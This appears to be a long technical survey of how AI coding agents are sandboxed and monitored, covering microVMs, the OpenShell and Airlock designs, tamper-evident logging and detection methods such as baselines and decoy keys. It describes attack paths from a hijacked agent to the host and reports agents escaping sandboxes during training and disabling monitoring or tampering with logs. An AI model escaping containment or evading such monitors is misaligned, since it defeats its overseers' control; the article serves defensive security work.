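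Neither design checks whether a connection should be allowed, so packets bound for an attacker's server can leave a microVM as easily as a container unless a firewall or gateway stops them. Prasakis distinguishes between the boundary that protects the host and the one that protects the data inside the sandbox, and a second kernel strengthens only the first. Many local sandboxes also mount the project folder directly from the host. This lets the agent change the real files and exposes more host code, because software on the host has to handle file requests from inside the microVM.

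### What a second kernel costs

*Tracekit Box* runs each agent job in its own Firecracker virtual machine and cites earlier work that puts the boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. The *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) found that containers did not take significantly longer to start in confidential virtual machines, which hide their memory from the host, than in ordinary ones.

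A few hundred milliseconds of startup time matters little for a ten-minute task but a lot for a single command. Wang and Zheng note that an agent may run commands dozens of times a minute. By their measurements, an agent running 30 commands a minute would spend about eight seconds of each minute waiting if every command had a new Docker container, and about a fifth of a second with Sandlock. It makes more sense to start one microVM for the task and put low-overhead filters around the commands inside it.

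Once a virtual machine is running, it isn't always slower than a container. In *ParaCell*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2026) timed a trivial system call at 96 nanoseconds in a virtual machine and 404 in a container. The container's call went to the host's kernel, where protections against data leaks through the processor's side effects added about 300 nanoseconds. The virtual machine's call avoided this delay by staying in its own kernel. But the virtual machine ran up to 50% slower on programs whose memory accesses often miss the processor's address cache, because each memory address needs two translations.

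MicroVMs perform worse when a company runs them inside virtual machines rented from a cloud provider, because operations that need the hypervisor then involve the provider's hypervisor as well as the company's own. Wu and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which this nesting increased container start-up time by 114% and reduced the throughput of programs with heavy input and output by a factor of up to 4.3.

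Memory is harder to conserve. A host often gives a virtual machine memory in 2-megabyte pages, which is faster than using the standard 4-kilobyte pages. But an agent's demand jumps whenever it starts a compiler or a browser and then falls, which leaves many of the larger pages partly used. When Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code on software repair tasks, the larger pages took up 23.3% more memory on average than the smaller ones would have.

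Wu and colleagues' own system, ParaCell, gives each container a separate kernel but runs it without the processor's virtualization mode. The kernel signals the host directly when it needs or frees memory, and memory overhead on the same kind of task fell to 0.4%. They estimate that users running agent tasks in a nested set-up would wait 24.8% less than with a conventional virtual machine using small pieces. With large pieces, the conventional machine was only 1% slower than ParaCell, so the choice is largely between speed and memory. Without nesting, ParaCell was 3.7% slower than the conventional design with small pieces.

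### Scoring enforcement from 0 to 4

Vendors use the word "sandbox" for all of these boundaries. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open scoring scheme that appeared in March 2026, tries to make them comparable. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4 for how hard its enforcement is to bypass. For the network layer, the scores look like this:

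| Score | Who or what enforces the limit | Network example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing | An open connection |
| 1, cooperative | The program itself, if it follows the convention | A proxy environment variable |
| 2, software | A separate program, which the operator can reconfigure | A proxy that receives all traffic whether or not programs cooperate |
| 3, kernel | The kernel, through a limit nobody can loosen during the session | A Landlock rule on ports |
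| 4, structural | The absence of the resource | A machine with no network device |

A proxy environment variable is a setting that programs can use to send their web traffic through a proxy. Package managers generally use it, but a script can bypass it and open its own connection. The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, gives this arrangement a score of 1, no matter how carefully written the proxy's rules are.

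The guide gives a Landlock rule a 3 because the kernel refuses connections to unlisted ports whatever the program does. A microVM without a network device gets a 4 because even an attacker who controls its kernel has no network card to send anything through. A container with no network interface looks the same from inside, but it relies on the host's kernel to keep the interface absent. The guide scores a limit that depends on the sandbox's outer boundary no higher than the boundary itself, and plain namespaces and cgroups get only a 2.

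The taxonomy scores granularity separately from strength, on a scale from 0 to 3, because a limit that is hard to bypass can still allow too much. The Landlock rule that opens port 443 is hard to bypass but lets an agent send source code to any website, while a proxy with a strength score of 2 can refuse everything except GET requests to the package registry. The strength scale also marks a limit down if an operator can change it from outside, even though someone who needs to cut off a running agent would want that ability.

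A product's scores across layers matter more than any single score. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a commentary by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains that a product counts as protected against data theft only if it scores at least 2 on files, network and credentials. E2B, a cloud service that runs agents in Firecracker virtual machines, is one of the strongest sandboxes on the list, with a 4 on separation from the host and a 4 on files. It still fails the test because it scores 1 on credentials, since the agent can read its keys. The taxonomy's remedy is to combine products and take the best score in each layer, which assumes that each product still works as intended alongside the others.

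The taxonomy includes scores for 26 products, and its first version is still open for community review. Nearly all the scores come from documentation rather than hands-on tests, according to the commentary. They are more useful as a list of questions for a vendor than as proof that a boundary holds. The commentary gives namespaces a score of 3, but the guide requires an added kernel filter for that score.

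### Fresh start, snapshot, destruction

Suppose an attacker plants an instruction that gets an agent to alter a package in a shared cache. When the task ends, its processes exit and their memory disappears, but as Ke points out, files outlive the process that wrote them. If the next task runs in the same sandbox, it loads the altered package. That task may be for a different project and have access to keys that the first one lacked, so the attacker can gain more from it than from the task they originally hijacked.

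The usual approach is to create a new sandbox for every task. The software company VirtusLab recommends creating an environment when a task starts, having it ready in under ten seconds so the agent doesn't have to wait, and destroying it when the task ends. Installing a large project's tools and packages from scratch would often take longer.

An operator can avoid the delay by using a snapshot, which is a saved copy of a machine's disk and sometimes its memory. The operator installs everything once, takes the snapshot and starts each task from a copy. Sandlock does something similar with processes. It prepares one process, then makes about 1,900 copies of it a second. The copies share the original's memory until they change it.

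Every copy contains whatever the original contained, so the operator should take the snapshot before the machine has handled untrusted material or received real keys. If the snapshot already includes an altered package, every machine started from it is compromised from the start.

Snapshots also help after something goes wrong. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes running each harness in a disposable virtual machine, with containers and seccomp filters inside it. Staff can snapshot the machine, inspect it and return it to an earlier state. Restoring a snapshot resets the machine but can't recall a message the agent has already sent.

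Destroying the sandbox removes its processes, memory and private disk, but not what the agent wrote to a folder mounted from the host. The taxonomy's scoring guide lists Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically), build-server settings and shell start-up files as things that can survive this way. Like the altered formatting tool in OpenAI's example, any of them could run later with the developer's permissions.

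An operator can't forbid such writes outright, because the corrected code has to leave the sandbox. Sandlock can hold an agent's file changes in a separate layer until someone accepts or discards them, and *Tracekit Box* requires a decision on each changed file before it reaches the host. Either way, a person or a program still has to distinguish a harmful edit from the useful ones.

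## Placing enforcement outside the agent

A proxy that refuses every upload gives no protection if the agent can switch it off or read the registry key from the proxy's memory. Effective enforcement therefore depends heavily on where the program that applies the policy runs and what an attacker has to break to reach it.

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* (August 2026) offers the rule "Above proposes; below decides." The model and the harness may request an action, but only the layers beneath them can authorize it. Plugins can replace core behavior in some harnesses, which is another reason not to rely on the harness for a guarantee. A related rule is that a system may remove an agent's permissions because of a high anomaly score but must never add permissions because of a low one.

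The boundary also has to exist before the agent starts. If the harness makes the sandbox a tool that the agent calls when it has code to run, the agent can choose not to call it.

The Linux vendor Red Hat studied more than 20 sandboxing products and found that they differ in how much they enclose. Some enclose the whole agent, while others run the agent's loop elsewhere and enclose its tools and code. A few enclose only the code the agent writes and leave the agent itself with its keys and full access to other services. Red Hat considers this last approach a reasonable starting point but no more, because it doesn't confine the agent process.

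### The four parts of OpenShell

OpenShell, the half of Nvidia's design that runs on the main processor, can enclose the whole agent. *Airlock*, a November 2026 paper from Imperial College London and Microsoft, divides the agent into four parts.

Users deal only with the gateway, where they create an agent, set its policy, supply the keys it may use and send it work. While the agent runs, the supervisor checks each outgoing request, adds keys where the policy allows them, and makes the permitted connections itself. The broker, a small unprivileged process in the sandbox, starts the agent as its child process and passes the agent's network requests to the supervisor. The compute driver puts the sandbox and the supervisor in separate containers or machines and blocks every network path out of the sandbox except its channel to the supervisor.

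Nvidia's documentation calls the broker "the sandbox", which is also its name for the enclosed environment. *Airlock* uses the clearer term.

NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes a start-up sequence in which the compute driver first builds the sandbox, the supervisor, the channel and the network block. The broker starts the agent only after the supervisor confirms that the boundary is in place, so the agent never runs without its limits, as in ContractWarden.

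The gateway also contains a policy prover. When an agent proposes a new network rule, the prover uses formal logic to check whether the rule would allow anything risky, such as sending keys to a new host or using a new request method. If it would, the rule is not approved automatically and a person decides. Progent's solver does much the same. NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture*, a design for agent workspaces that a company manages centrally, is stricter because an operator has to add each new destination, and neither the user nor the agent can request one while the agent is running.

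### One connection, from socket call to reply

Suppose the test run on the laptop needs a library from packages.example.com, and the registry asks for its key. The request takes this route:

1. The package manager makes a system call to open a connection. A seccomp filter suspends the call and notifies the broker.
2. The broker identifies the program that made the call. It uses the kernel's process records for this, not the name that the program gives itself.
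3. The broker forwards the request to the supervisor. All the agent's traffic shares one encrypted connection, but each TCP connection has its own stream within it, so a slow download doesn't hold up a name lookup or a command to stop the agent.
4. The supervisor compares the request with the policy. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, for services that the operator has configured it can allow a read while blocking a write through the same interface.
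5. If the request passes, the supervisor replaces the placeholder with the real registry key.
6. The supervisor opens the real connection from its own side of the boundary and relays the bytes in both directions.

The package manager needs no changes, because the result behaves like an ordinary connection. Name lookups take the same route and go through the same check.

The trap in the first step is there mainly to make permitted traffic work. Suppose a program found a way to open a connection that the seccomp filter missed. It would still have no route out, because the compute driver has blocked everything except the channel to the supervisor. How it does so depends on the software that runs the sandbox. (Kubernetes, in the table, is a system that runs containers across many machines, in small groups called pods.)

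| Sandbox runs in | Supervisor runs in | What blocks other network paths |
|---|---|---|
| Docker or Podman | Its own container | The agent's container has no networking |
| Kubernetes | Its own pod | A network rule allows traffic only to the supervisor |
| A virtual machine | A process on the host | The virtual machine has no network device |

The same policy gives the same decisions in all of these because the supervisor and its policy engine don't change. The strength of the block varies, and by the taxonomy's scoring, a virtual machine without a network device is the hardest to bypass.

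If the supervisor disconnects, the broker freezes the agent. If the supervisor doesn't reconnect and resume the agent within a limited time, the software that runs the sandbox ends the workload. This design fails closed, meaning that the agent stops when its protection is missing. A hijacked broker could presumably skip the freeze, but the agent would gain little because its only route out of the sandbox goes through the disconnected supervisor.

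The broker also holds little that an attacker could use. It can verify the supervisor's access token but can't create one, because it has only the public half of the gateway's signing key. It has no service keys and no token for the gateway. Each restart of a sandbox produces new tokens, and the old ones stop working.

### How the design changed during 2026

NVIDIA has moved OpenShell's supervisor since publishing its first technical post on OpenShell in March 2026. *How OpenShell Works*, an earlier edition of NVIDIA's documentation, describes a supervisor that "runs inside every sandbox workload" and starts the agent as a restricted child process. In that design, the proxy and the policy engine also ran inside the sandbox, and the gateway sent the supervisor the real keys.

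Those restrictions could stop a hijacked agent from reading the supervisor's memory. But if the agent exploited a flaw that gave it full privileges within the workload, it could take the keys and change the decisions. Red Hat stresses that a compromised agent in OpenShell has no credentials to steal. In the earlier design, this was true of the agent's own process, but an attacker who had taken over the workload around it could still steal credentials.

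By October, OpenShell's supervisor ran outside the sandbox. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as running "completely separate to the sandbox", and the current documentation places it on the trusted side of the boundary and the broker on the untrusted side with the agent. Descriptions of OpenShell from the spring of 2026 are therefore out of date about where the supervisor runs, which is the point that matters most for security.

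### From the broker to the host

Suppose a planted instruction hijacks the agent, and the attacker then breaks through one component after another.

An attacker who controls the broker is no longer subject to the Landlock rules that the broker imposes on the agent, and can open any file in the sandbox that the broker's account can open. They can also misreport to the supervisor which program is making a request. If the report is false, the supervisor can't enforce rules that depend on the program, such as Red Hat's example of a rule that lets the agent's own program reach GitHub but blocks every other program in the sandbox from doing so. The supervisor still refuses destinations that no rule permits. The keys also stay with the supervisor, though the attacker can use them for permitted requests.

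An attacker who controls the kernel beneath the agent can do much more damage in some arrangements than in others. If the agent and supervisor run in Docker containers on one machine, they share a kernel, so the attacker also gets the supervisor, with its keys, policy and logs. The same happens in Kubernetes if the cluster puts both pods on one machine. If the agent has its own virtual machine, the attacker controls only that machine's kernel. Landlock no longer protects the files inside, but the supervisor runs as a process on the host, and the virtual machine still has no network device to send anything through.

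With control of the host, the attacker can read the supervisor's memory and change its policy in every one of these arrangements.

NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* describes a similar sequence for its managed workspaces, where each user's agent runs in a virtual machine. If an attacker gains full privileges in that machine, the design relies on measures outside it, such as monitoring the network, revoking the user's login and using a switch to stop the machine. The document says the component holding the keys "can be hosted" where such an attacker can't reach them, so this protection depends on how the operator sets up the system. The design doesn't cover attacks on the hypervisor, which NVIDIA leaves to the virtual machine provider.

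*Airlock* plans for the possibility that the host is compromised. It cites an October 2026 OpenAI report on agents that escaped from several kinds of sandbox during training.

### Three placements

*Airlock* compares three places to put the supervisor. In this sketch, each pair of square brackets encloses one compromise domain, and the double bars mark a barrier that the processor and its firmware maintain.

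```
(a) Conventional sandbox
    [ host:  agent, supervisor ]

(b) One confidential VM
    [ host ]  ||  [ VM:  agent, supervisor ]

(c) Airlock
    [ host ]  ||  [ VM 1:  agent ]  ||  [ VM 2:  supervisor ]
```

In a conventional sandbox, such as a container or an ordinary virtual machine, software on the host separates the agent from its supervisor, so anyone who controls the host controls both.

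The host of an ordinary virtual machine can read all of the machine's memory through the hypervisor. In a confidential VM, the processor and a small amount of trusted firmware prevent the host from reading or altering the machine's private memory. The host still controls when the machine runs and how much memory it gets, so it can stop the machine.

Running the agent and the supervisor in one confidential VM protects both from the host, which is useful for a company that doesn't trust its cloud provider, but it doesn't protect the supervisor from the agent. If the agent takes over the VM's kernel, it also controls the supervisor, just as it would if the two ran in Docker containers that share a kernel.

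Airlock runs the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential VMs. An attacker who controls the agent's kernel, the host or both still has to break the supervisor's VM, or the processor and firmware that protect it.

### Checking what a confidential VM runs

The host starts the confidential VM, so it could start an altered version with a supervisor that approves everything. Attestation lets someone detect this remotely. It works roughly as follows in Arm's version of confidential VMs, which Airlock uses.

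The firmware computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the VM's initial state, including its kernel and start-up settings. When someone wants to check the VM, the firmware produces a token containing this hash and a fresh challenge value, which shows that the token is new. That person supplies keys only if the hash matches the one they expect.

A matching hash shows which software started, but not whether anyone has since exploited a flaw in it or whether the agent is honest.

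### How Airlock works

The agent's VM contains OpenShell's sandbox, with the broker and the agent, and a small launcher. The Airlock VM contains the gateway, the supervisor and the compute driver, plus a file server and a log service. They work together like this:

1. Both VMs start. Each gives the firmware a policy that identifies the other by its hash.
2. The firmware checks that the two policies agree and that the hashes match its own measurements. It then opens a region of memory that only these two VMs can use. It also removes any memory that the agent's VM shares with the host, and blocks further sharing. Nobody can change the policies after this.
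3. The compute driver has the launcher create the sandbox. The supervisor connects to the broker, and the broker starts the agent.
4. When a program in the sandbox opens a network connection, the broker sends the request through the shared memory. The supervisor checks it as usual and connects to the outside through a network card that the Airlock VM controls.
5. When a program opens a file, the agent's kernel sends the request through the shared memory to the file server, which checks it against the file policy and then serves or refuses it.

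The fifth step adds the most to OpenShell, which normally restricts file access with Landlock in the agent's own kernel. Airlock keeps Landlock as a first layer, but the Airlock VM also controls the storage that holds the agent VM's whole file system, including system files. The outer check therefore also covers the broker, the launcher and the kernel.

Separate VMs usually exchange data and notifications with the host's help. Airlock adds a firmware function that lets one VM notify another directly, which cut the median round-trip time for a signal from 38.5 to 9.9 microseconds. More importantly, it gives a hostile agent fewer ways to pass information to a host that an attacker also controls. Some remain because the host still handles certain device settings for the agent's VM, and an agent could encode data in those settings or in their timing.

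The paper claims that the file policy still holds after an attacker takes over the agent's kernel, but this may be only partly true. The rules apply to named user accounts, and the agent's kernel fills in the account on each file request. The user's policy covers the account that the sandbox runs under, while Airlock's built-in rules cover processes with full privileges. An attacker in the kernel could presumably label every request as coming from a privileged process, so that only the built-in rules applied. How much this exposes depends on how strict those rules are. The network policy doesn't have this problem for destinations, because the supervisor opens every connection itself.

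Another approach divides a single confidential VM internally. *Airlock* describes Hecate, a 2022 system for AMD processors that puts a small trusted hypervisor inside the VM, beneath the ordinary kernel. Hecate can already run a firewall there. Separate VMs require more new mechanisms, but they keep all the enforcement code outside the VM that the agent may take over.

### A log outside the machine

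*Airlock* reports that audits after recent incidents found agents that had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. In Airlock, the agent's VM has no access to the log service. The log service also copies its records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. This protects the log even if the Airlock VM is compromised.

The log covers the policies in force, decisions on files, connections the sandbox opens, and traffic that leaves the Airlock VM. Comparing the connections the sandbox requested with the traffic that left would reveal a connection that bypassed the supervisor's usual path. The service records every file creation, renaming and deletion, but it summarizes reads and writes for each open file because they are too frequent to list individually.

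Each record contains a hash of the one before it, so an altered record no longer matches the hash in the next one. The service groups records into windows, normally two seconds long, and sends each group to the external ledger, which returns a signed receipt. If nothing happens, the service still adds a record every ten seconds, so an investigator can distinguish an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

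New HTTPS connections get stricter treatment because they can't be undone. The supervisor's request waits at a gate, and the connection opens only after the external ledger has confirmed the record. File accesses, name lookups and unencrypted web requests go ahead immediately, and their records follow shortly after.

An attacker who takes over the Airlock VM can erase at most the last few seconds of file accesses, lookups and unencrypted requests. They can't alter anything already in the ledger, but each entry holds at most 8 kilobytes. When a group of records is larger than that, the ledger keeps a fingerprint of the whole group and a count of the records that didn't fit. If the attacker deleted those extra records, the deletion would be detectable, but the contents would be lost. Records written after the takeover are unreliable because the attacker controls the log service.

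Attestation connects the log to the software that produced it. The log's first record is the Airlock VM's attestation token, which is tied to the key that signs in to the ledger and to the machine's current boot. An outsider can then check the platform, the policy and the actions together. *Airlock* suggests that a booking website could use this to verify that a request comes from an agent running under a known policy. The website would still have to judge whether that policy was sensible.

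### What the separation costs

No commercially available processor supported Arm's confidential VMs when the team built Airlock. They used an emulator to check that it worked, and measured its speed on a small development board, a Radxa Rock 5B+, with software imitating the missing security hardware.

The comparison system was unmodified OpenShell in one confidential VM, placement (b) in the sketch. The agent was OpenClaw, using the model GPT-6.1 Sol over the internet. It did 12 tasks from WildClawBench, a benchmark for personal agents, and repeated each task six times in each arrangement. Four tasks mainly used the disk, four the memory and processor, and four the network. Both arrangements had the same total memory and number of processor cores, but Airlock had to divide them between its two VMs.

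This table shows mean values for OpenShell alone and for Airlock without its external log. Local system time excludes time spent waiting for the model and for remote tools such as web search. A model step is one call to the model.

| Tasks | Total time (s) | Local system time (s) | Model steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 66.7 → 64.3 | 15.3 → 16.5 | 8.7 → 7.7 |
| Memory | 86.0 → 95.8 | 14.7 → 19.6 | 10.3 → 10.5 |
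| Network | 104.3 → 114.1 | 16.5 → 25.9 | 11.2 → 13.3 |
| All | 85.7 → 91.4 | 15.5 → 20.7 | 10.1 → 10.5 |

On average, total time rose by 7% and local system time by 33%. Total time rose less because model calls made up more than 70% of it.

The 7% figure is rough because the number of steps the model took varied by chance. With Airlock, the model took fewer steps in the disk tasks, which therefore finished faster despite the extra checks, and more steps in the network tasks. Dividing local system time by the number of steps removes some of this variation. Airlock increased the time per step by 28% overall and by 22–32% in the three groups, which is probably the better estimate of its local overhead.

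Turning on the external log raised mean task time again, from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds, about 11% above OpenShell alone. Nearly all of the increase from 91.4 seconds came from the gate for HTTPS connections. Each new connection waited 259 milliseconds on average, mostly for the ledger service to respond, and a task opened an average of 14.6 connections, mainly to call the model. Reusing connections would reduce the number of waits, but an agent that contacted hundreds of websites would wait noticeably longer in total. Logging file requests added almost no time, even in the busiest run, which spent 0.16 seconds recording 236,000 of them.

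Separate tests of single operations found that Airlock slows large messages and bulk transfers but not small messages. A 64-byte message and its reply took 31 microseconds between the agent's side and the supervisor's side, compared with 35 between two processes in one VM. But a 256-kilobyte message took 375 microseconds instead of 172, and the rate for bulk transfers fell by 51–70%. Even the lowest rate, 4.1 gigabits a second, exceeded the 2.5 gigabits a second that the board's network card can carry, so an agent downloading a large file would be unlikely to notice the slowdown on this board, though it might on a server with a much faster card.

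Most disk operations slowed by no more than 14%. The exception was fsync, a system call that makes a program wait until its data is safely on disk. When a test called it after every small write, each write took 2.5 times as long and throughput fell by 35%, because the request had to cross to the Airlock VM and wait there for the disk. This could slow an agent that runs a database, but would rarely affect one that edits source files.

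The designers expect real hardware to do better, mainly because newer interrupt controllers could deliver signals from the disk and network card without involving the host. This is plausible but untested. They also didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct, so the times include failed attempts, and the figures can't show whether the extra delays or refusals made the agent worse at its work.

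### What Airlock leaves open

These tests measured speed. *Airlock* argues that the design's structure makes it secure, but it reports no exercise in which attackers tried to break the finished prototype. Such an exercise might have exposed flaws, though it couldn't have proved the system secure.

Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to verify is hard to meet here too. The trusted computing base includes the processor, its firmware and everything in the Airlock VM, including a full Linux kernel. The agent can't make system calls to that kernel, which removes most of the usual ways to attack it. But the Airlock VM has to process file requests and network data that a hostile machine may have crafted to trigger a flaw. By default, its kernel handles the network data directly, because this was faster on the test board than using an ordinary process. Operators who care more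 about security than speed might prefer the slower option, because an attacker who exploited a flaw there would at first control only that process.

Airlock does not guarantee protection against denial of service. An attacker who controls the host can refuse to run either VM, and can shut down or delay the agent at any time. Physical attacks are also out of scope. The confidential VMs protect memory but not disks, so an attacker who controls the storage could replace its contents with an older copy. The team has built an early version that adds an encrypted file system to detect this.

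Running the design on Intel's confidential VMs would require changes to Intel's own trusted module, and AMD's confidential VMs are even harder to adapt. The paper names a DPU as another possible place to run the checks, which is the direction Nvidia has taken with Sentry.

A company that controls its own servers may reasonably decide that it doesn't need all of this. OpenShell, with the agent in an ordinary virtual machine, already keeps the keys and the network policy out of the agent's reach even after the agent's kernel is compromised. Airlock adds protection in case the agent also escapes to the host. An escaped agent might still use another network connection on the host, but it wouldn't have the user's keys, because those never leave the Airlock VM.

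None of these placements changes what the policy permits, and *Airlock* excludes the misuse of permitted services from its guarantees. If a hijacked agent uploaded the wrong project to an approved code repository, the ledger would hold a reliable record of when it connected. But the ledger stores only details about network connections, so an investigator would need another source to learn what the agent sent.

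## Detecting that a boundary has been crossed

Even with a log that nobody can alter, someone has to work out which entries matter. Some record a refused request, such as when the test run on the laptop asks for the developer's private key and gets an error. In that case the boundary has worked. Other entries record something that shouldn't exist, such as a connection the supervisor never made, a process running outside the sandbox, or a new file in a folder where the agent has no permission to write. In these cases the boundary may have failed.

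A refused request and a sign that the boundary has failed call for different responses. A refused request gains the agent nothing, and the operator can still trust the component that refused it. The operator has time to log the event, explain the refusal to the agent and watch what it does next. After a sign of failure, the operator no longer knows what the agent can reach, and any information from inside the same compromise domain may be false, including the log of refusals. It usually makes sense to cut the agent off before looking for the cause.

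A sign of failure can also have an ordinary explanation. In Strands Box, the policy engine's history omits reads of files the user has directly granted access to. An investigator who compared this history with the kernel's records would find reads that seemed unapproved.

### Why one refusal is often innocent

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public benchmark. Under the strictest of their three policies, the agents had no administrator rights, could write to only a few folders and could reach only a fixed list of about 200 domains. Although there was no attacker, 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete records hit at least one block.

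Runs that hit the network block averaged 10.5 network refusals, while runs that tried something needing administrator rights averaged only 1.4 refusals of that kind. Five tasks produced half of all the refusals, including one that asked the agent to count the tokens in a dataset it couldn't download. An alarm set to go off at ten refusals would probably have detected difficult downloads more than anything else.

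For a coding agent, a spike in denied calls means little unless the operator knows how many refusals the same task normally produces. This makes the common rule that such a spike is a strong signal of prompt injection in progress look doubtful. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on Kubernetes, uses this rule, which may hold for agents that are rarely refused.

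The agents in *Permission Denied* were not warned of the policy, and a blocked website returned only an error code, which may explain some of their persistence. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that a refusal name the person or rule behind it, as in AWS's Slack example, and state that the action did not happen. It acknowledges that it is still unknown whether models then stop trying the same action in another form.

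There is some evidence that a clear notice helps. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents had to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice telling them to withdraw. All of them withdrew when the prompt didn't mention authorization. When the prompt claimed that the owner had approved the check, GPT-4o withdrew in only 20% of runs, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code always withdrew. GPT-4o is an old model and the task was harmless, so the percentages may not carry over to newer models or riskier tasks. A clear refusal also makes the agent's next step more informative. An agent that repeats a request after a bare error may just be handling a routine fault, but one that carries on after an explanation must have some other reason, even if it is only a conflicting instruction from the user.

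Refusals have a more basic limit as a signal. They don't occur when an agent misuses something that the policy allows.

### System calls, processes and hashes

The kernel can record what programs do, whether or not the policy allows it. Monitoring tools such as Falco use eBPF to watch system calls and alert on unexpected shells, connections or file writes. Tetragon, a similar tool, can also kill the process responsible. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives the example of a sandbox that should contain no access token for the cluster. Tetragon kills any process that tries to open the path where such a token would normally be.

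That rule works well because almost no legitimate task needs the token. The "unexpected shell" rule works well for a web server, which should never start a shell, but badly for a coding agent, which uses one constantly. How well such a rule works depends on how well the operator knows what the agent will never need.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) derives such rules from the agent's task. The rules alone detected 75% of attacks in the team's own test suite. *ActPlane* (2026) adds rules about sequences of events and gives the agent the reason when it stops an action. On 361 safety tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behavior that occurred without it and added 1.9–8.4% to the total running time. ContractWarden's designers measured a much larger slowdown for ActPlane on file-heavy workloads. ActPlane doesn't try to enforce rules about the content an agent writes.

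All these tools depend on the kernel. *Agent-Warden* (2026) traces the files that each process used, and assumes that no attacker has gained kernel privileges. If an attacker has, the trace may be incomplete or false, which is one reason to read the host's memory from a DPU instead.

A hash can show whether someone has altered a program. The operator records the hashes of the supervisor, the broker and the system's own programs, and a monitor recomputes them at intervals. Unless the operator has just installed an update, a changed supervisor is strong evidence of a failed boundary, because no task gives the agent a reason to change it. This check doesn't help with a script the agent has just written, because the operator has no correct hash to compare it with, and running the script doesn't change the hash of the Python interpreter. Hashing files on disk also misses changes an attacker makes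 to a program's memory while it runs.

### Why a baseline fits an agent poorly

Another approach is to record what a system normally does and flag departures from it. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) lists many intrusion detectors that learn from graphs of what each process started, read or wrote. The approach suits a fixed service such as a payroll server. The server runs the same code, reads the same folders and connects to the same database every day, so a new program on it is worth investigating.

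A coding agent writes and runs a new program for almost every task, and it may start a compiler one day and a browser the next. A baseline of normal behavior drawn from only a few tasks makes every new task look like an attack, but one that covers everything the agent has ever done may be so broad that an attack falls within it.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tests a classifier that labels finished sessions of MCP tool calls as normal or attacked. One version uses only metadata, mainly tool names and reply lengths. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random attacked session above a random normal one, was 0.898 when the training and test sessions came from the same tasks (0.5 is no better than guessing). On tasks it hadn't seen, the score fell to 0.640, because the classifier had largely learned which tools each task uses.

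Reading the content of the calls helped a lot. The best version turned the arguments and replies into numerical summaries, passed those to a set of decision trees, and scored 0.975 on unseen tasks. It detected 92.7% of the attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of the normal ones. On a second benchmark, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the same method detected only 64.3% and wrongly flagged 27.4%.

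Both test sets are public benchmarks that Zavrak didn't write. But in the first, all the attacks targeted a single model, while the normal sessions came from eight, so the classifier may partly have learned to detect that model's style. The classifier also needs the whole session before it can produce a result, so it is useful for audits but too late to stop an attack. Zavrak didn't measure the overhead.

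In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) try to make the baseline work by keeping a separate one for each goal. MI9 is a monitoring framework, designed mainly at the bank Barclays, that records an agent's plans and changes of goal as well as its tool calls. It compares the current mix of events with the baseline for the current goal using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of the two mixes is from their average. On the usual scale, the divergence is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

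Suppose an agent that fixes tests normally spends 60% of its actions on reading files, 30% on running commands and 10% on web requests. Today the shares are 30%, 20% and 50%, a divergence of about 0.15. The operator can set a threshold below that and get an alert, but the divergence would be the same whether the agent was reading the manual of an unfamiliar library or sending out the source code.

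MI9 therefore treats such drift as a risk factor rather than a violation, and may respond with closer monitoring or a human review. It accepts a new baseline only when a declared change of goal fits the agent's behavior. It also has fixed rules about sequences of events, such as one that requires a manager's approval within 60 seconds of a requested bank transfer. But some agent software exposes only the agent's actions, so MI9 cannot use its plans or goals.

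In its evaluation, MI9 detected 99.81% of violations across 1,033 scenarios, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing tools. It blocked 57.8% of the attempts before they took effect. These figures deserve little weight because a language model wrote the scenarios, a second model generated the monitoring logs, and a further model call judged the results. The reported false positive rate is false alarms divided by detections, so it doesn't show how often ordinary work would trigger an alert. Wang and colleagues give no figure for overhead and say the framework still needs testing on live systems.

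A baseline is more promising for an agent with a small set of recurring jobs. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) compares each tool call with records of legitimate runs, including where each argument came from. A fast classifier allows or blocks the clear cases and passes only the ambiguous ones to a second check. The agent's own model has to fill in the source of each argument with every call, so this information is weaker evidence than a record made by the kernel.

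### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, also called a canary or honeytoken, is a fake key that an operator plants where an intruder might look. No legitimate user should need it, so any attempt to use it triggers an alarm. The idea is older than AI agents. *PHANTOM* (2026) mentions honeywords, fake entries in a password database. If someone tries to log in with one, the operator learns that the database has been stolen.

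In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys on AI agents. He built a mock web service with made-up records and a debug page that leaked the real access key. In a first trial, he left the leak open and placed decoys elsewhere on the service. The agent ignored them all, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. It had no reason to explore because it had already found what it needed.

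Ghifiardi then compared three versions of the debug page, with 20 sessions each:

| Debug page | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the gateway cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the real key | 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 |
| Shows a decoy key | 0 | 19 |

All the prevention came from removing the leak. The decoy added detection, which is still valuable because the operator of the second version wouldn't have known that an agent was trying to steal the records. In the remaining session with the decoy, the agent presented a key that the service didn't recognize and then ran out of turns.

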